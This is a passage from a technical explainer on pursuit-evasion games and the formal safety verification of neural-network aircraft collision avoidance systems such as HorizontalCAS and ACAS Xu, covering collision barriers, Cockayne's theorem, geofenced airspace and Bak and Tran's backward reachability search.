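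Mitchell acknowledged in 2020 that one step of that proof was circular, and credited André Platzer with spotting the error. The version in Mitchell's 2002 doctoral thesis is sound, though its claim about states exactly on the boundary is slightly weaker.

Computers solve the equation approximately, on a grid. Mitchell and colleagues compared their result with about 240,000 points from the exact solution and found an average error of less than 3% of a cell's width and a maximum of about one cell. The program is designed for accuracy and its errors can go either way, so its computed set, unlike the marked cells in the HorizontalCAS proof, may leave out states that belong in it.

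The choice of coordinates also affects whether a grid can resolve the set. When Mitchell put the pursuer at the origin, the edge of the set was too thin for the program to capture. With the evader at the origin, the same game gave a thicker set that even a fairly coarse grid could represent.

The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. The 2005 program ran well with up to three variables and slowly with four or five. By 2020, researchers had computed reachable sets for a linear system with a billion variables and no inputs, but Mitchell's example of progress with two opposing inputs was a linear system with twelve variables. Because the two-aircraft game has an exact solution, it is useful for checking new methods, and *HJ-Gauss* (2026) still uses it this way.

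Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin also tested their sets on recorded air traffic. They treated each pair of aircraft as two games, with each aircraft as the pursuer in one, and used the air traffic controllers' minimum separation of five nautical miles as the collision distance. In about 1,600 cases from the control centre at Oakland, California, their method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. Because the pilots were not chasing each other, this tested the sets as a warning zone and gives no evidence about evasion under attack.

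### How the intruder wins from head-on

The barrier separates the forced-collision set from the states in which the ownship can escape. If both aircraft play optimally from a state on the barrier, their separation shrinks to exactly the collision distance and then gets no smaller. Merz built the barrier by tracing optimal play backwards from these grazing contacts.

In the head-on case, the ownship must turn left or right, and the two are equally good. If the ownship turns right as hard as it can, the intruder turns towards the same side, which is its own left, until it is heading along a tangent to the ownship's turning circle. The intruder then flies straight along the tangent while the ownship keeps turning.

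If the encounter began exactly on the barrier, the ownship reaches the tangent point when the intruder is a distance $r$ behind it. Both aircraft are then flying in the same direction at the same speed, so the gap stops closing. If they had started slightly closer, the intruder would have come within $r$.

The starting distance follows from Mitchell's equations 17 and 18, which give the coordinates of the barrier's tip. The simplification here and the distances in feet are not Mitchell's own. For a relative heading of 180° and no sideways offset, the equations reduce to

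$$\tan s - s = \frac{b}{2}, \qquad \frac{d}{R} = \frac{2}{\cos s}$$

where $d$ is the starting distance and $2s$ is the angle, in radians, through which the ownship turns while the intruder flies straight.

Plane geometry gives the same result. With all lengths measured in turn radii, the two aircraft begin on circles of radius 1 whose centres are $d$ apart, on the same side of the line between them. The tangent that crosses between these circles has length $\sqrt{d^2-4}$, which equals $2\tan s$ when $d = 2/\cos s$. The intruder flies a distance $2s$ along this tangent, and the remaining $2\tan s - 2s$ must equal the collision distance $b$.

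For $b = 0.5$, the solution is $s = 0.818$ and the barrier is 2.93 turn radii away. This agrees with Mitchell's 2020 paper, where a point 2.9 radii away lies just inside the tip. For two aircraft flying at 200 ft/s and turning at 3° per second, with a collision distance of 500 ft, $s$ is 0.556 and the barrier is 2.355 turn radii away, or about 9,000 ft. Both aircraft first turn through 58° in 19 seconds. The intruder then flies straight for 21 seconds while the ownship turns through another 64°.

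At other relative headings, the intruder has to start closer. Buzikov and Galyaev found that the barrier changes form when the collision distance exceeds 0.671 turn radii. At 0.131 radii, the barrier has the same form as in Merz's example. Buzikov and Galyaev's formulas give the following distances for the same two aircraft.

| Relative heading | Farthest start from which the intruder can force an NMAC |
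|---|---|
| 180° (head-on) | 9,000 ft |
| 150° | 7,700 ft |
| 120° | 5,900 ft |
| 90° | 4,300 ft |
| 60° | 3,100 ft |
| 30° | 2,100 ft |
| 0° (parallel) | 500 ft |

In their study of the ACAS Xu networks, Bak and Tran begin encounters at 60,760 ft, the range at which the system becomes active. This is almost seven times the head-on distance in the table. Aircraft closing at 400 ft/s take more than two minutes to go from the first distance to the second, so a system that reacted at its full range would have ample time to avoid the forced-collision set.

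The margin shrinks at higher speeds because the turn radius grows in proportion to speed at a constant turn rate. At 1,200 ft/s, the highest speed in the networks' training range, the head-on barrier is at 48,200 ft by the same calculation. The aircraft cover the 12,500 ft between activation and the barrier in about five seconds.

### Why the forced-collision set is bounded

Merz gives a simple reason why an identical intruder cannot force a collision from every starting position. Once the two aircraft are on parallel headings, the ownship can copy every turn the intruder makes. Both then fly paths of the same shape, and the separation between them never changes, whether the intruder is behind, ahead or abeam.

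When the headings differ, the ownship can use the opposite rule and mirror the intruder, answering each clockwise turn with an equally fast anticlockwise one and vice versa. Let $h(\theta)$ be the unit vector in direction $\theta$. The intruder's velocity relative to the ownship is

$$v\,[h(\theta_i) - h(\theta_o)] = 2v \sin\!\left(\frac{\theta_i-\theta_o}{2}\right) n$$

where $n$ is a unit vector at right angles to the direction midway between the two headings. Equal and opposite turns leave this midway direction unchanged, so $n$ does not change either. Relative to the ownship, the intruder can only move back and forth along one fixed line. It never gets closer than the line does, and the distance from the ownship to that line is the distance at which the aircraft would have passed if both had flown straight.

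An identical intruder outside the collision distance can therefore force an NMAC only if the aircraft are already on course for one. The shape of the barrier is consistent with this. Merz compares its head-on cross-section to a Gothic arch. The sides are parallel and exactly $2r$ apart for the first two turn radii, then curve in to a point. For the aircraft in the example, the arch is 1,000 ft wide and 9,000 ft long, and begins to narrow at about 7,600 ft. An intruder approaching head-on from 5,000 ft away with a sideways offset of 600 ft cannot force an NMAC, because the ownship can match every sideways move.

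On a collision course, mirroring is not enough, and the ownship also needs distance. Suppose the ownship turns as hard as it can towards the intruder's heading, taking the shorter way round, and so stays on one circle. The intruder can keep the headings from matching only by turning just as hard in the same direction, but then it also flies in a circle and makes no net progress towards the ownship. If the intruder straightens out to make progress, the difference between the headings shrinks by one radian for every turn radius that the centre of its turning circle moves.

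The headings start at most $\pi$ radians (half a turn) apart, so the intruder can gain at most $\pi$ turn radii this way. The positions of the aircraft on their circles can add two more. If the aircraft start more than $(\pi + 2)R + r$ apart, about 20,100 ft in the 200 ft/s example, the ownship either reaches a parallel heading safely and starts copying the intruder, or circles indefinitely without a collision. This distance is more than twice what the exact barrier requires, but the argument applies to every relative heading and doesn't require solving a differential equation.

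### The 2019 statement

Julian and Kochenderfer state that the intruder can chase the ownship into a near mid-air collision (NMAC). For two aircraft with equal speeds and turn limits, this is true inside the barrier, where the ownship cannot escape under any controller.

Outside the barrier, the statement may be true of a particular controller. An ownship that ignores all traffic and flies straight will collide with a head-on intruder from 30,000 ft away in about 74 seconds, though it could have escaped easily. The HorizontalCAS networks are more capable than this, but their training did little to reward the right defence. The intruder in their decision process turned at random, so copying or mirroring a determined pursuer would have earned no extra reward. To show that the chase works against these networks, someone would have to find an intruder trajectory that catches them from outside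 the barrier.

The statement is false as a claim about every controller and every start. An ownship that starts anywhere outside the barrier and steers correctly avoids a collision with an identical intruder for as long as the chase lasts.

The HorizontalCAS proof complicates this conclusion because its encounters can start with the intruder directly overhead. An identical intruder that starts there on the same heading can use the copying rule itself, matching every turn and staying overhead until the vertical separation is gone and an NMAC occurs. If the intruder has the same speed and turn limits, no controller that steers only horizontally can pass a test that includes such starts. A proof for identical aircraft would have to exclude these starts, for example by starting every encounter at the edge of sensing range.

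Even then, the 2019 method could flag a controller as unsafe when it escapes correctly. Copying the pursuer keeps the relative position fixed, so the computed set would spread from cell to cell, as it does in a tail chase at equal speed.

### What escape requires

On the barrier itself, the ownship can avoid a collision only if it knows the intruder's position and heading exactly, reacts without delay and makes the best turn at every moment. The barrier is also infinitely thin, so a computer that rounds its numbers will almost never find the aircraft exactly on it. Buzikov and Galyaev therefore have the ownship start its manoeuvre in a thin layer outside the barrier, where a collision would be unavoidable if the collision distance $r$ were a fraction $\delta$ larger. If the calculations are precise, the ownship can then keep the closest approach to at least $(1+\delta)r$.

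Delay moves the point of no return farther out. In the head-on example, the aircraft close at 400 ft/s, so each second before the ownship's first turn adds at least 400 ft to the 9,000 ft it needs. The five seconds that TCAS allows for the pilot's response add 2,000 ft. When each aircraft flies at 200 ft/s, there is room for this delay because the system becomes active at 60,760 ft. At 1,200 ft/s each, the same delay uses up 12,000 of the 12,500 ft available.

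Once the headings are parallel, delay does less harm. If the ownship repeats the intruder's path exactly but $d$ seconds late, the separation can change by at most $2vd$, however many turns the intruder makes. At 200 ft/s, this is 400 ft for a one-second lag and 2,000 ft for five seconds. A lasting heading error is worse, because an uncorrected error of 1° can shrink the separation by 3.5 ft every second for as long as the chase continues.

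Missing information also enlarges the region that the ownship must avoid. Mitchell considers vehicles that know each other's relative position but not heading. To be safe, the ownship must then treat a position as dangerous if any intruder heading would make it so. The resulting region is still bounded. Mitchell also notes that several pursuers might work together to herd an evader into a collision that none of them could force alone, and the barrier for two aircraft does not protect against this.

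The ownship must also keep defending itself for as long as the intruder keeps chasing. While the ownship copies the intruder's turns, the intruder controls where both aircraft go and can keep the ownship from its destination without coming close to the ownship. To land or rejoin its route, the ownship has to stop copying and make its own turns, which gives the intruder new chances to close the distance by cutting inside them.

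## Faster or more agile intruders, and confined airspace

Copying or mirroring a pursuer works only if the ownship is as fast as the pursuer and has room to fly wherever the chase leads. If it lacks either, the forced-collision set can grow to include every starting state, in which case no controller can guarantee safety from any of them.

### Cockayne's theorem

The mathematician E. Cockayne worked out in 1967 when a pursuer can catch an evader from every starting state. Both move in a plane at constant speed with limited lateral acceleration. Each knows the other's position and heading, but not how the other is turning or will turn. Hayoun and Shima (2018), in *Necessary Conditions for “Hit-to-Kill” in Missile Interception Engagements*, summarise the result: the pursuer can always reach the evader's exact position if and only if it is faster and at least as manoeuvrable. For an intruder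 and an ownship with maximum turn rates $W_i$ and $W_o$, this means

$$v_i > v_o \qquad \text{and} \qquad v_i W_i \ge v_o W_o$$

The product of an aircraft's speed and maximum turn rate is its maximum lateral acceleration. A 400 ft/s intruder therefore only needs to match the maximum lateral acceleration of a 200 ft/s ownship to be able to catch it from anywhere, despite making much wider turns.

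In the proof, the intruder attacks along a line of sight that never rotates. The line of sight joins the two aircraft. Let $\beta_i$ and $\beta_o$ be the angles between this line and the two headings. The line keeps its direction as long as both aircraft move sideways from it equally fast:

$$v_i \sin\beta_i = v_o \sin\beta_o$$

The intruder first makes whatever turns bring this about and leave it pointing towards the ownship. The ownship may get further away during these turns, as the evader can in *Nonholonomic directional pursuit and evasion* (2026), a related study in which the pursuer also varies its speed.

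From then on, the intruder answers each of the ownship's turns so that the two sides stay equal. Differentiating the equation shows that this takes $\cos\beta_o/\cos\beta_i$ times the ownship's lateral acceleration. Because the intruder is faster, its heading lies closer to the line of sight than the ownship's path does, so this factor never exceeds 1. An intruder with at least the ownship's lateral acceleration can therefore always keep the line steady. Meanwhile the gap closes at a rate of

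$$v_i\cos\beta_i - v_o\cos\beta_o \ \ge\ v_i - v_o$$

and the aircraft must eventually meet.

If the intruder is no faster than the ownship, an ownship already flying directly away can stay ahead by holding its course. If the intruder is faster but has less lateral acceleration, the ownship can wait until the intruder is close and then turn harder than the intruder can.

Rublein proved that a pursuer with greater speed and greater acceleration at right angles to its path also always succeeds in three dimensions. The pursuer again keeps the line of sight parallel to its original direction. Hayoun and Shima describe Rublein's condition as sufficient, so a pursuer that does not meet it might still win from every start. The theorem also uses the same acceleration limit for climbing and turning, whereas collision avoidance systems that command climbs assume separate limits on vertical acceleration.

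### A drone and an airliner

Suppose the ownship is a drone that flies at 200 ft/s and turns at up to 3° per second, which gives it a lateral acceleration of 10.5 ft/s². The intruder is an airliner flying at 800 ft/s. An aircraft in a level turn has a lateral acceleration of gravity times the tangent of its bank angle, so a 25° bank gives the airliner 15 ft/s². Its turn radius is about eight miles, and it needs nearly three minutes to reverse course. It nevertheless meets both of Cockayne's conditions, so a pilot determined to hit the drone could do so. Once the line of sight stopped rotating, the airliner would cover the last ten nautical miles in under two minutes.

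If the airliner can bank at only 15°, its lateral acceleration is 8.6 ft/s², less than the drone's, and the second condition fails. The drone can then avoid being at exactly the same point as the airliner from some starting configurations. But an NMAC only requires the airliner to come within 500 ft. If the airliner is overtaking from directly behind when the drone makes a single hard turn, and the airliner immediately banks the same way, the drone gets at most about 190 ft to its side. After about 20 seconds, the drone is flying so far across the line of sight that the airliner can keep up again. A well-timed series of turns might do better, but Cockayne's theorem does not settle whether the drone could stay 500 ft away indefinitely.

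Only half of the theorem therefore carries over to an NMAC. A pursuer that can reach the ownship's exact position must come within 500 ft on the way, so the two conditions still guarantee a collision. Matching the ownship's lateral acceleration, however, is no longer always necessary. Patra, Jha and Hota (2026), in *Finite-Time Capture by a Dubins Pursuer Against Unknown Evader Strategies*, prove this for an evader that can change direction instantly, which no turn-limited pursuer can match. Their pursuer steers by its distance $d$ from the evader and its own angle to the line of sight:

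$$w_i = \frac{v_i\sin\beta_i}{d} + k\beta_i$$

The first term cancels the rotation of the line of sight that the pursuer's own motion causes, and the second turns its nose towards the evader. The pursuer does not need to know where the evader is heading. Patra and colleagues show that, with a suitable $k$, it comes within a distance $r$ from every start if

$$W_i > \frac{v_i}{r} + \pi\,\frac{v_o}{r}\sqrt{\frac{v_i}{2(v_i-v_o)}}$$

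With $r$ = 500 ft, a drone at 30 ft/s satisfies this condition against one at 20 ft/s if it can turn at a little over 12° per second. At 800 ft/s, the first term alone is 92° per second, far faster than any airliner can turn. The result therefore matters for slow drones, whose turning circles can be smaller than the distance that defines an NMAC.

None of these theorems limits how long the chase may last. An intruder that is 1 ft/s faster than the ownship and starts 10,000 ft directly behind it needs more than two and a half hours to close to 500 ft. A drone with a half-hour battery would have landed long before then. A proof of safety for unlimited time must fail against such an intruder, but a proof that covers a single flight could succeed if the two aircraft start far enough apart.

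### The suicidal pedestrian

An ownship may be able to estimate an approaching drone's speed without knowing how sharply it can turn. Exact barriers exist for two vehicles with different speeds and turn radii. However, Exarchos, Tsiotras and Pachter (2015) point out in *On the Suicidal Pedestrian Differential Game* that these barriers are hard to use in practice, because the evader must know in advance exactly how well its opponent can manoeuvre and must measure the opponent's heading continuously.

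*Prying Pedestrian Surveillance-Evasion* (2024) proposes assuming the worst case, in which the pursuer can turn instantly. The name refers to a pedestrian chasing a car, the reverse of Isaacs's homicidal chauffeur game, in which a fast car with limited steering chases a slow but nimble pedestrian. According to the paper, the spread of quadcopters and other agile vehicles has renewed interest in such games.

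If the intruder can change its heading instantly, its present heading does not matter. The state then has only two variables, the intruder's distance $x$ to the ownship's right and its distance $y$ ahead. Besides this position, the ownship needs only an upper limit on the intruder's speed, because the intruder can imitate a slower one by zigzagging.

If the intruder is faster than the ownship, Cockayne's theorem implies that it can force a collision from any starting position. Otherwise, it can do so only from a set of states enclosed by a barrier. Exarchos and colleagues trace the barrier backward in time from the moment when the intruder grazes the collision circle of radius $r$. At that moment, the intruder is flying straight at the ownship, and the ownship is moving away just fast enough to cancel the approach. The intruder's bearing from the ownship's nose is then $\bar{s} = \arccos(-\alpha)$,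 where $\alpha = v_i/v_o$ is the speed ratio.

Until then, the ownship has been turning away as hard as it can on a circle of radius $R$, while the intruder has flown in a straight line to the point of contact. If the ownship has turned through an angle $\theta$, the encounter began at

$$x = R(\cos\theta - 1) + (r + \alpha R\theta)\sin(\bar{s}-\theta)$$

$$y = R\sin\theta + (r + \alpha R\theta)\cos(\bar{s}-\theta)$$

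These equations give the right-hand side of the barrier, from $\theta = 0$ to the angle at which $x$ returns to zero. The left-hand side is its mirror image. For an ownship flying at 200 ft/s and turning at 3° per second, with a collision distance of 500 ft, the barrier has the following dimensions.

| Intruder's speed | Farthest point ahead | Farthest point to each side |
|---|---|---|
| Over 200 ft/s | no limit | no limit |
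| 200 ft/s | 9,600 ft | 2,700 ft |
| 185 ft/s | 8,800 ft | 2,300 ft |
| 150 ft/s | 7,000 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 100 ft/s | 5,000 ft | 1,000 ft |

An identical intruder can force an NMAC from 9,000 ft head-on, so the ability to turn instantly adds only about 600 ft. It makes far more difference at the sides. An intruder 3,800 ft ahead of the ownship and 2,000 ft to its right, on a parallel heading, can force a collision if it can turn instantly. With the same turn limit as the ownship, it cannot, because the ownship can copy its turns and keep it away indefinitely. An ownship that treated all traffic as able to turn instantly would have to keep well clear of many aircraft that could not force a collision.

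The ownship's best response is to turn hard away from the side the intruder is on, whatever the speeds and distances. Exarchos and Tsiotras also prove, in *An Asymmetric Version of the Two Car Pursuit-Evasion Game*, that an intruder no faster than the ownship can never reach the ownship's exact position once the ownship is no longer moving towards it, even if the ownship never turns again.

With a collision distance of 500 ft, the ownship sometimes has to turn away from an equally fast intruder to escape. For example, an intruder 2,000 ft directly to one side could come within 500 ft in 19 seconds if the ownship flew straight. That position is outside the barrier, so the ownship can still escape by turning away.

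*An Optimal Bearing-Only-Information Strategy for Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020) derives the same barrier from a game in which the ownship tries to maximise the minimum distance between the two aircraft. This version also gives the best manoeuvre after the intruder has crossed the collision radius, when the original game has ended but the aircraft may not yet have touched.

Choosing which way to turn is harder with several intruders. In *UAV Collision Avoidance based on the Solution of the Suicidal Pedestrian Differential Game*, Exarchos, Tsiotras and Pachter (2016) rank pursuers by how soon each could catch the ownship, because the nearest is not necessarily the most dangerous.

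### Geofences and corridors

In open airspace, an ownship can stay ahead of an equally fast pursuer by flying straight on, but a drone inside a geofence, a virtual boundary it must not cross, eventually runs out of room to do this.

Mathematicians know this problem as the lion and the man. A lion chases a man around an enclosed arena, and both have the same top speed and can turn instantly. In a disc, the man can keep the lion from ever reaching his exact position. But Yufereva (2016), in *Lion and Man Game in Compact Spaces*, proves that a lion that keeps heading for the man's current position gets within any chosen distance greater than zero. The result holds for a wide class of closed, bounded regions, including every convex one in the plane.

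The proof divides the chase into short steps. In each step, the lion moves a distance $\varepsilon$ towards where the man was at the start of the step, and the man moves at most $\varepsilon$. The distance between them therefore cannot grow, and it stays the same only if the man runs directly away from the lion. To keep the lion at a distance forever, the man would have to follow a path ever closer to an infinite straight line, which cannot fit in a bounded region.

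The man in Yufereva's game can stop and turn freely, so an ownship with a limited turn rate has fewer ways to evade than he does. An equally fast intruder that turns instantly can therefore force an NMAC from any starting positions inside a convex geofence, provided the ownship stays inside.

The lion can also win when it is less agile than its prey. In *Capturing an Omnidirectional Evader in Convex Environments using a Differential Drive Robot*, Ruiz and Isler (2015) replace the lion with a two-wheeled robot that has to slow down to turn, while the evader has the same top speed and can turn freely. The robot first moves to a line across the arena, close enough to the evader's position along that line to catch it if it tries to cross. When the evader moves quickly along the line, the robot keeps pace and drives it towards the wall. Otherwise, the robot shifts the line closer to the evader.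 The evader has less and less room until the robot catches it.

This robot can stop and turn on the spot, so it resembles a quadcopter more than an aeroplane. Neither result covers an intruder that must keep moving and has the same turn radius as the ownship. But the ownship's defence of copying such an intruder fails inside a geofence, because the intruder can lead both aircraft to the boundary, where the ownship must either cross it or stop copying.

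*Capture Pursuit Games on Unbounded Domains* (Alexander, Bishop and Ghrist, 2009) gives an exact condition for capture when the players take turns moving and can go in any direction. The pursuer wins if the region is bounded on the evader's side of a line drawn through the pursuer at right angles to the line of sight. In a corridor open at both ends, that side is always unbounded, so the evader can escape. If one end is closed and the pursuer is between the evader and the open end, the evader is trapped.

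A real ownship may also be unable to reverse. With a turn radius of 3,820 ft, it needs a corridor at least 7,640 ft wide to turn around. If the corridor is 3,000 ft wide and the ownship enters parallel to its sides, it can never point more than about 53° away from the corridor's direction without eventually leaving it. It therefore always moves forward, and its sideways speed never exceeds 160 ft/s. An intruder that waits far ahead and can turn instantly only has to match the ownship's position across the corridor until the ownship reaches it. It can do this at 160 ft/s, which is slower than the ownship, however far ahead it starts.

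In a closed arena, a speed advantage helps the evader but may not be enough. *Best Laid Plans of Lions and Men* (2017) describes earlier work by Flynn and Lewin on how close a lion can get to a faster man in a circular arena. An ownship would have to keep the intruder more than 500 ft away.

The same paper recounts that, in the open plane, several lions as fast as the man can catch him if and only if he starts inside the polygon they form. If he is even slightly faster, no finite number of lions can catch him, but this result concerns exact capture and does not guarantee that he can keep a fixed distance from them.

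An operator who requires a drone to always stay inside a geofence or a narrow corridor therefore cannot also guarantee its safety against every equally fast intruder. A guarantee is possible if the drone may leave when threatened, or if something keeps such intruders out. It may also be possible to prove safety for a short flight, since the intruder needs time to close in.

The table gives the forced-collision set for each combination of speed, agility and airspace. Distances are for an ownship flying at 200 ft/s and turning at 3° per second. "Closed" means a bounded convex area that the ownship may not leave.

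| Intruder's speed | Intruder's agility | Airspace | Forced-collision set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | At least equal lateral acceleration | Open | Every state |
| Faster | Less lateral acceleration | Open | Every state if the intruder's turning circle is small enough; otherwise unsettled |
| Equal | Turns instantly | Open | Bounded, up to 9,600 ft ahead |
| Equal | Same turn limit | Open | Bounded, up to 9,000 ft ahead |
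| Half the ownship's | Turns instantly | Open | Bounded, up to 5,000 ft ahead |
| Equal | Turns instantly | Closed | Every state |
| Slower | Turns instantly | Closed | Depends on the speed ratio and the size of the area |

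## ACAS Xu networks: collisions with an intruder that flies straight

Bak and Tran showed in 2022 that the ACAS Xu networks can steer an ownship into an intruder that never turns or changes speed. They had set out to prove that the 45 networks, which researchers had been using since 2017 to test open-loop verifiers, were safe.

Every assumption favours the networks. The sensors are perfect, the ownship obeys each advisory exactly and immediately, and both aircraft hold their speed. The aircraft start more than 60,760 ft apart, where the system is still inactive. Their speeds cover the networks' whole training range, from 100 to 1,200 ft/s for the ownship and from 0 to 1,200 ft/s for the intruder. Even so, the attempted proof usually found a real collision in less than a minute.

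### Working backwards from a collision

Tracing a collision back in time requires finding the states in which the network would have issued the command that led to it. This is hard to compute for a continuous range of states. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that no scalable algorithm yet does it directly.

Bak and Tran avoid the difficulty by changing the controller slightly. They divide the states into cells and round each state to a representative point of its cell before running the network. The network then gives the same advisory everywhere in a cell, so one run per cell is enough to determine it. The method works for networks of any size or design, provided they have few inputs.

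Rounding affects only what the network receives. The aircraft still move continuously, and their motion over one second can be reversed exactly. The trick is to describe each aircraft by its velocity components instead of its heading. With a constant turn rate $c$, in radians per second, the Dubins equations become linear:

$$\dot{x} = v^x, \qquad \dot{y} = v^y, \qquad \dot{v}^x = -c\,v^y, \qquad \dot{v}^y = c\,v^x$$

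Flying for one second multiplies the state by a matrix $e^{A_c}$, so going back one second multiplies it by the inverse, $e^{-A_c}$. Multiplying by the inverse turns a polytope, a region with flat faces, into another polytope without loss of precision.

The search starts by dividing all the collision states into pieces. With cells of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5°, there are 4 squares of position, 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 of intruder speed and 240 of heading. Each combination has five possible previous advisories and two vertical cases, in which the aircraft either are at the same altitude throughout or lose vertical separation just as they meet. That makes 1,267,200 pieces.

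Take one piece $S$, and suppose the ownship was flying advisory $a$ during the last second. For each advisory $a'$ that could have come before it, the search computes

$$S' = \{\, x \in e^{-A_a} S \;:\; N_{a'}(\mathrm{round}(x)) = a \,\}$$

where $N_{a'}$ is the network that the system uses after advisory $a'$. The condition after the colon filters out states in which the network would have ordered something else. The search then treats $S'$ in the same way, until no states are left or it reaches a cell that lies entirely beyond 60,760 ft. In the second case, the rounded system has a path from a valid start to a collision.

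This method, unlike the HorizontalCAS one, carries back only the part of a cell that the set occupies, so the grid gives the intruder no advantage.

### From the rounded networks to the original ones

The search cannot miss a collision of the rounded system. The final state of any such collision lies in one of the pieces. The state one second earlier lies in the exact predecessor of that piece, and the filter keeps it because the rounded network issues the required advisory there. The same is true of every earlier second back to the start. So if the search finds no valid start, the rounded system has no collision.

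A collision in the rounded system may not occur with the original networks, because they receive slightly different inputs. Bak and Tran therefore simulate the original system from a point in the middle of the set of starting states. If the simulation does not end in a collision, they halve one of the cell dimensions and search again.

They prove that this process ends either with a proof for the rounded system or with a real collision. Suppose the original system has a small ball of starting states that all receive the same sequence of advisories and all end in a collision. Each second of flight applies an invertible linear map, so the ball has become an ellipsoid with nonzero volume by the time of the collision. Once the pieces are small enough, one of them fits inside the ellipsoid, and tracing it backward finds a real collision. If a collision requires an exactly tuned starting state,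 no such ball exists, and the proof relies instead on the finite precision of the networks' 32-bit numbers. The process could take impractically long to exhaust that precision.

A collision that recurs when replayed with the original networks is a failure of those networks, regardless of which grid was used to find it. A proof of safety, however, applies only to the rounded networks, so a manufacturer relying on one would have to build the rounding into the aircraft's software, where the networks would behave like a large lookup table.

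### Four avoidable collisions

Bak and Tran publish second-by-second data for four collisions. The last column of the table uses these data and the same equations of motion to show what another command would have achieved.

| Encounter | Ownship's speed | Intruder's speed | Final separation | Separation with a different command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 309 ft | Over 4,000 ft with a strong left turn |
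| Tail chase | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 254 ft | 4,300 ft with no turn |
| Different altitudes | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 498.5 ft | Over 600 ft with no turn in the last 7 seconds |
| Slower intruder | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 471 ft | 700 ft by continuing the weak left turn |

In the crossing encounter, the intruder approached from ahead and to the left. The network advised a weak right turn as soon as the intruder came within range. The ownship kept turning right until it was flying in nearly the same direction as the intruder, which was eight times as fast. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range might fix this, though it would probably require retraining. But the existing range gave the ownship enough room. It was about 6,200 ft from the intruder's track when the first advisory came, and a strong turn at 140 ft/s has a radius of 2,700 ft. By circling to the left, it could have stayed more than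 4,000 ft from the track indefinitely.

The tail chase is worse because the network caused the danger. When the network commanded a right turn, the intruder was 54,500 ft behind, and the ownship was already more than 2,000 ft to one side of the intruder's track and moving away from it. Over the next 54 seconds, the ownship turned parallel to the intruder's course and then across it. Without the network's commands, the intruder would have passed 4,300 ft away.

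The fourth encounter lasts 159 seconds. Seventeen seconds before it ends, the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. The networks receive the intruder's bearing as an angle between −180° and 180°, and both values mean directly behind. The bearing therefore changes by only 1.3°, but the input jumps from −179.3° to 179.4°. The advisory switches from weak left to strong right, which brings the ownship back across the intruder's path. Bak and Tran consider the jump a strong candidate for the cause of the collision. The Cartesian inputs of the HorizontalCAS networks do not jump in this way.

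In all four encounters, the intruder was faster than the ownship. If it had also been able to turn at the ownship's rate, it could have forced a collision from any starting position, by Cockayne's theorem. But these intruders flew straight, and the ownship could have avoided them all. The four starts are in the controller-unsafe set even under the tightest possible intruder bound. Bak and Tran ran only the networks, so it is unclear how many of these errors came from the score table.

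### Speeds at which the proof succeeds

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried faster ownships. They proved the rounded system safe for ownship speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s and any intruder speed up to 1,200 ft/s. The proof covered 3.7 million pieces and took 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. In the next lower band of ownship speeds, 950 to 1,000 ft/s, they found the collision at different altitudes.

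The proof includes intruders exactly as fast as the ownship, which the HorizontalCAS analysis could not handle. If the intruder also has the same heading, the relative position of the two aircraft never changes, so the backward search might continue forever without reaching a valid start. Bak and Tran acknowledge that such endless paths are possible in theory but never encountered one.

The result has limited practical value. A speed of 1,000 ft/s is almost 600 knots, faster than most airliners cruise. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,200 ft/s each can cross the 1,000 ft width of the NMAC zone in less than half a second, between two checks. Bak and Tran say that existing techniques could cover the time between checks by enlarging the collision set.

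At the HorizontalCAS speeds of 200 and 185 ft/s, the method proved the rounded ACAS Xu networks safe in 60.6 seconds on 128 processors. That is at most about two CPU-hours, compared with 227 for Julian and Kochenderfer's original analysis of smaller networks. However, the older proof applies to unrounded networks and includes encounters that begin with the intruder overhead, whereas the newer one starts every encounter outside the system's range.

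Bak and Tran also tested how often random simulation would have found collisions. They drew starting states uniformly from the operating range and ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each vertical case. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average, or one in 88,000 encounters. With different altitudes, the average was 0.07 per batch, or one in 21 million encounters.

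Simulation therefore showed that the networks were unsafe, but it was misleading about the speeds at which collisions can occur. In the 150 million runs at the same altitude, no collision involved an intruder slower than 928 ft/s or an ownship faster than 452 ft/s. The backward search found collisions with an intruder at 390 ft/s and with an ownship at 882 ft/s. An engineer who relied on the simulations might have restricted the system to speeds that only appeared safe.

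### Forward proofs

Other researchers have analysed the original networks without rounding by computing forwards from smaller sets of starting states. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) fixed the ownship's speed at 700 ft/s and the intruder's at 600 ft/s. The intruder flies straight and first appears 8,000 ft away. They divided its possible positions and headings into 198,764 cells, bounded the motion over continuous time and split any cell that failed, up to twice. After 12 days of computation, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states.

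The other 9.7% are flagged without explanation. The method itself contributes to the number flagged. To keep the computation manageable, Clavière and colleagues allow at most five boxes of states at each step. When there are more, they merge the closest ones, which adds states that the aircraft cannot reach.

An NMAC may be unavoidable from a few of the flagged starts. In this model, the first advisory takes effect only after one second. If the intruder is exactly head-on at 8,000 ft, a strong turn from then on gives a closest approach of about 485 ft, so no controller limited to these advisories could prevent an NMAC. This is true only for a small set of starts close to head-on. Coverage was lowest, at around 75%, for intruders approaching from ahead and to one side, where the ownship has more time. For example, if the intruder approaches on a collision course from 45° to the left, a strong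 right turn leaves more than 1,000 ft of separation, so the low coverage there must come mainly from the networks or the method.

Clavière and colleagues propose using the incomplete result to switch the aircraft to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in a state without a proof.

In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues defined ten encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, including crossings, tail chases and one head-on approach. In each, the ownship may start up to 5,000 ft to either side of a chosen point and up to 200 ft in front of or behind it. They used star sets, which enclose the possible states more tightly than boxes do, and verified all ten encounters with two tools, nnenum and NNV. On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per encounter and NNV took about 39 hours.

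The networks turn the right way in Manzanas Lopez and colleagues' tail chase, where the ownship flies at 463 ft/s and the intruder at 900 ft/s. They do not in Bak and Tran's tail chase, which has different speeds and a different starting angle. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues' ten proofs around ten chosen encounters cannot rule out such failures elsewhere, and they do not claim to cover all states.

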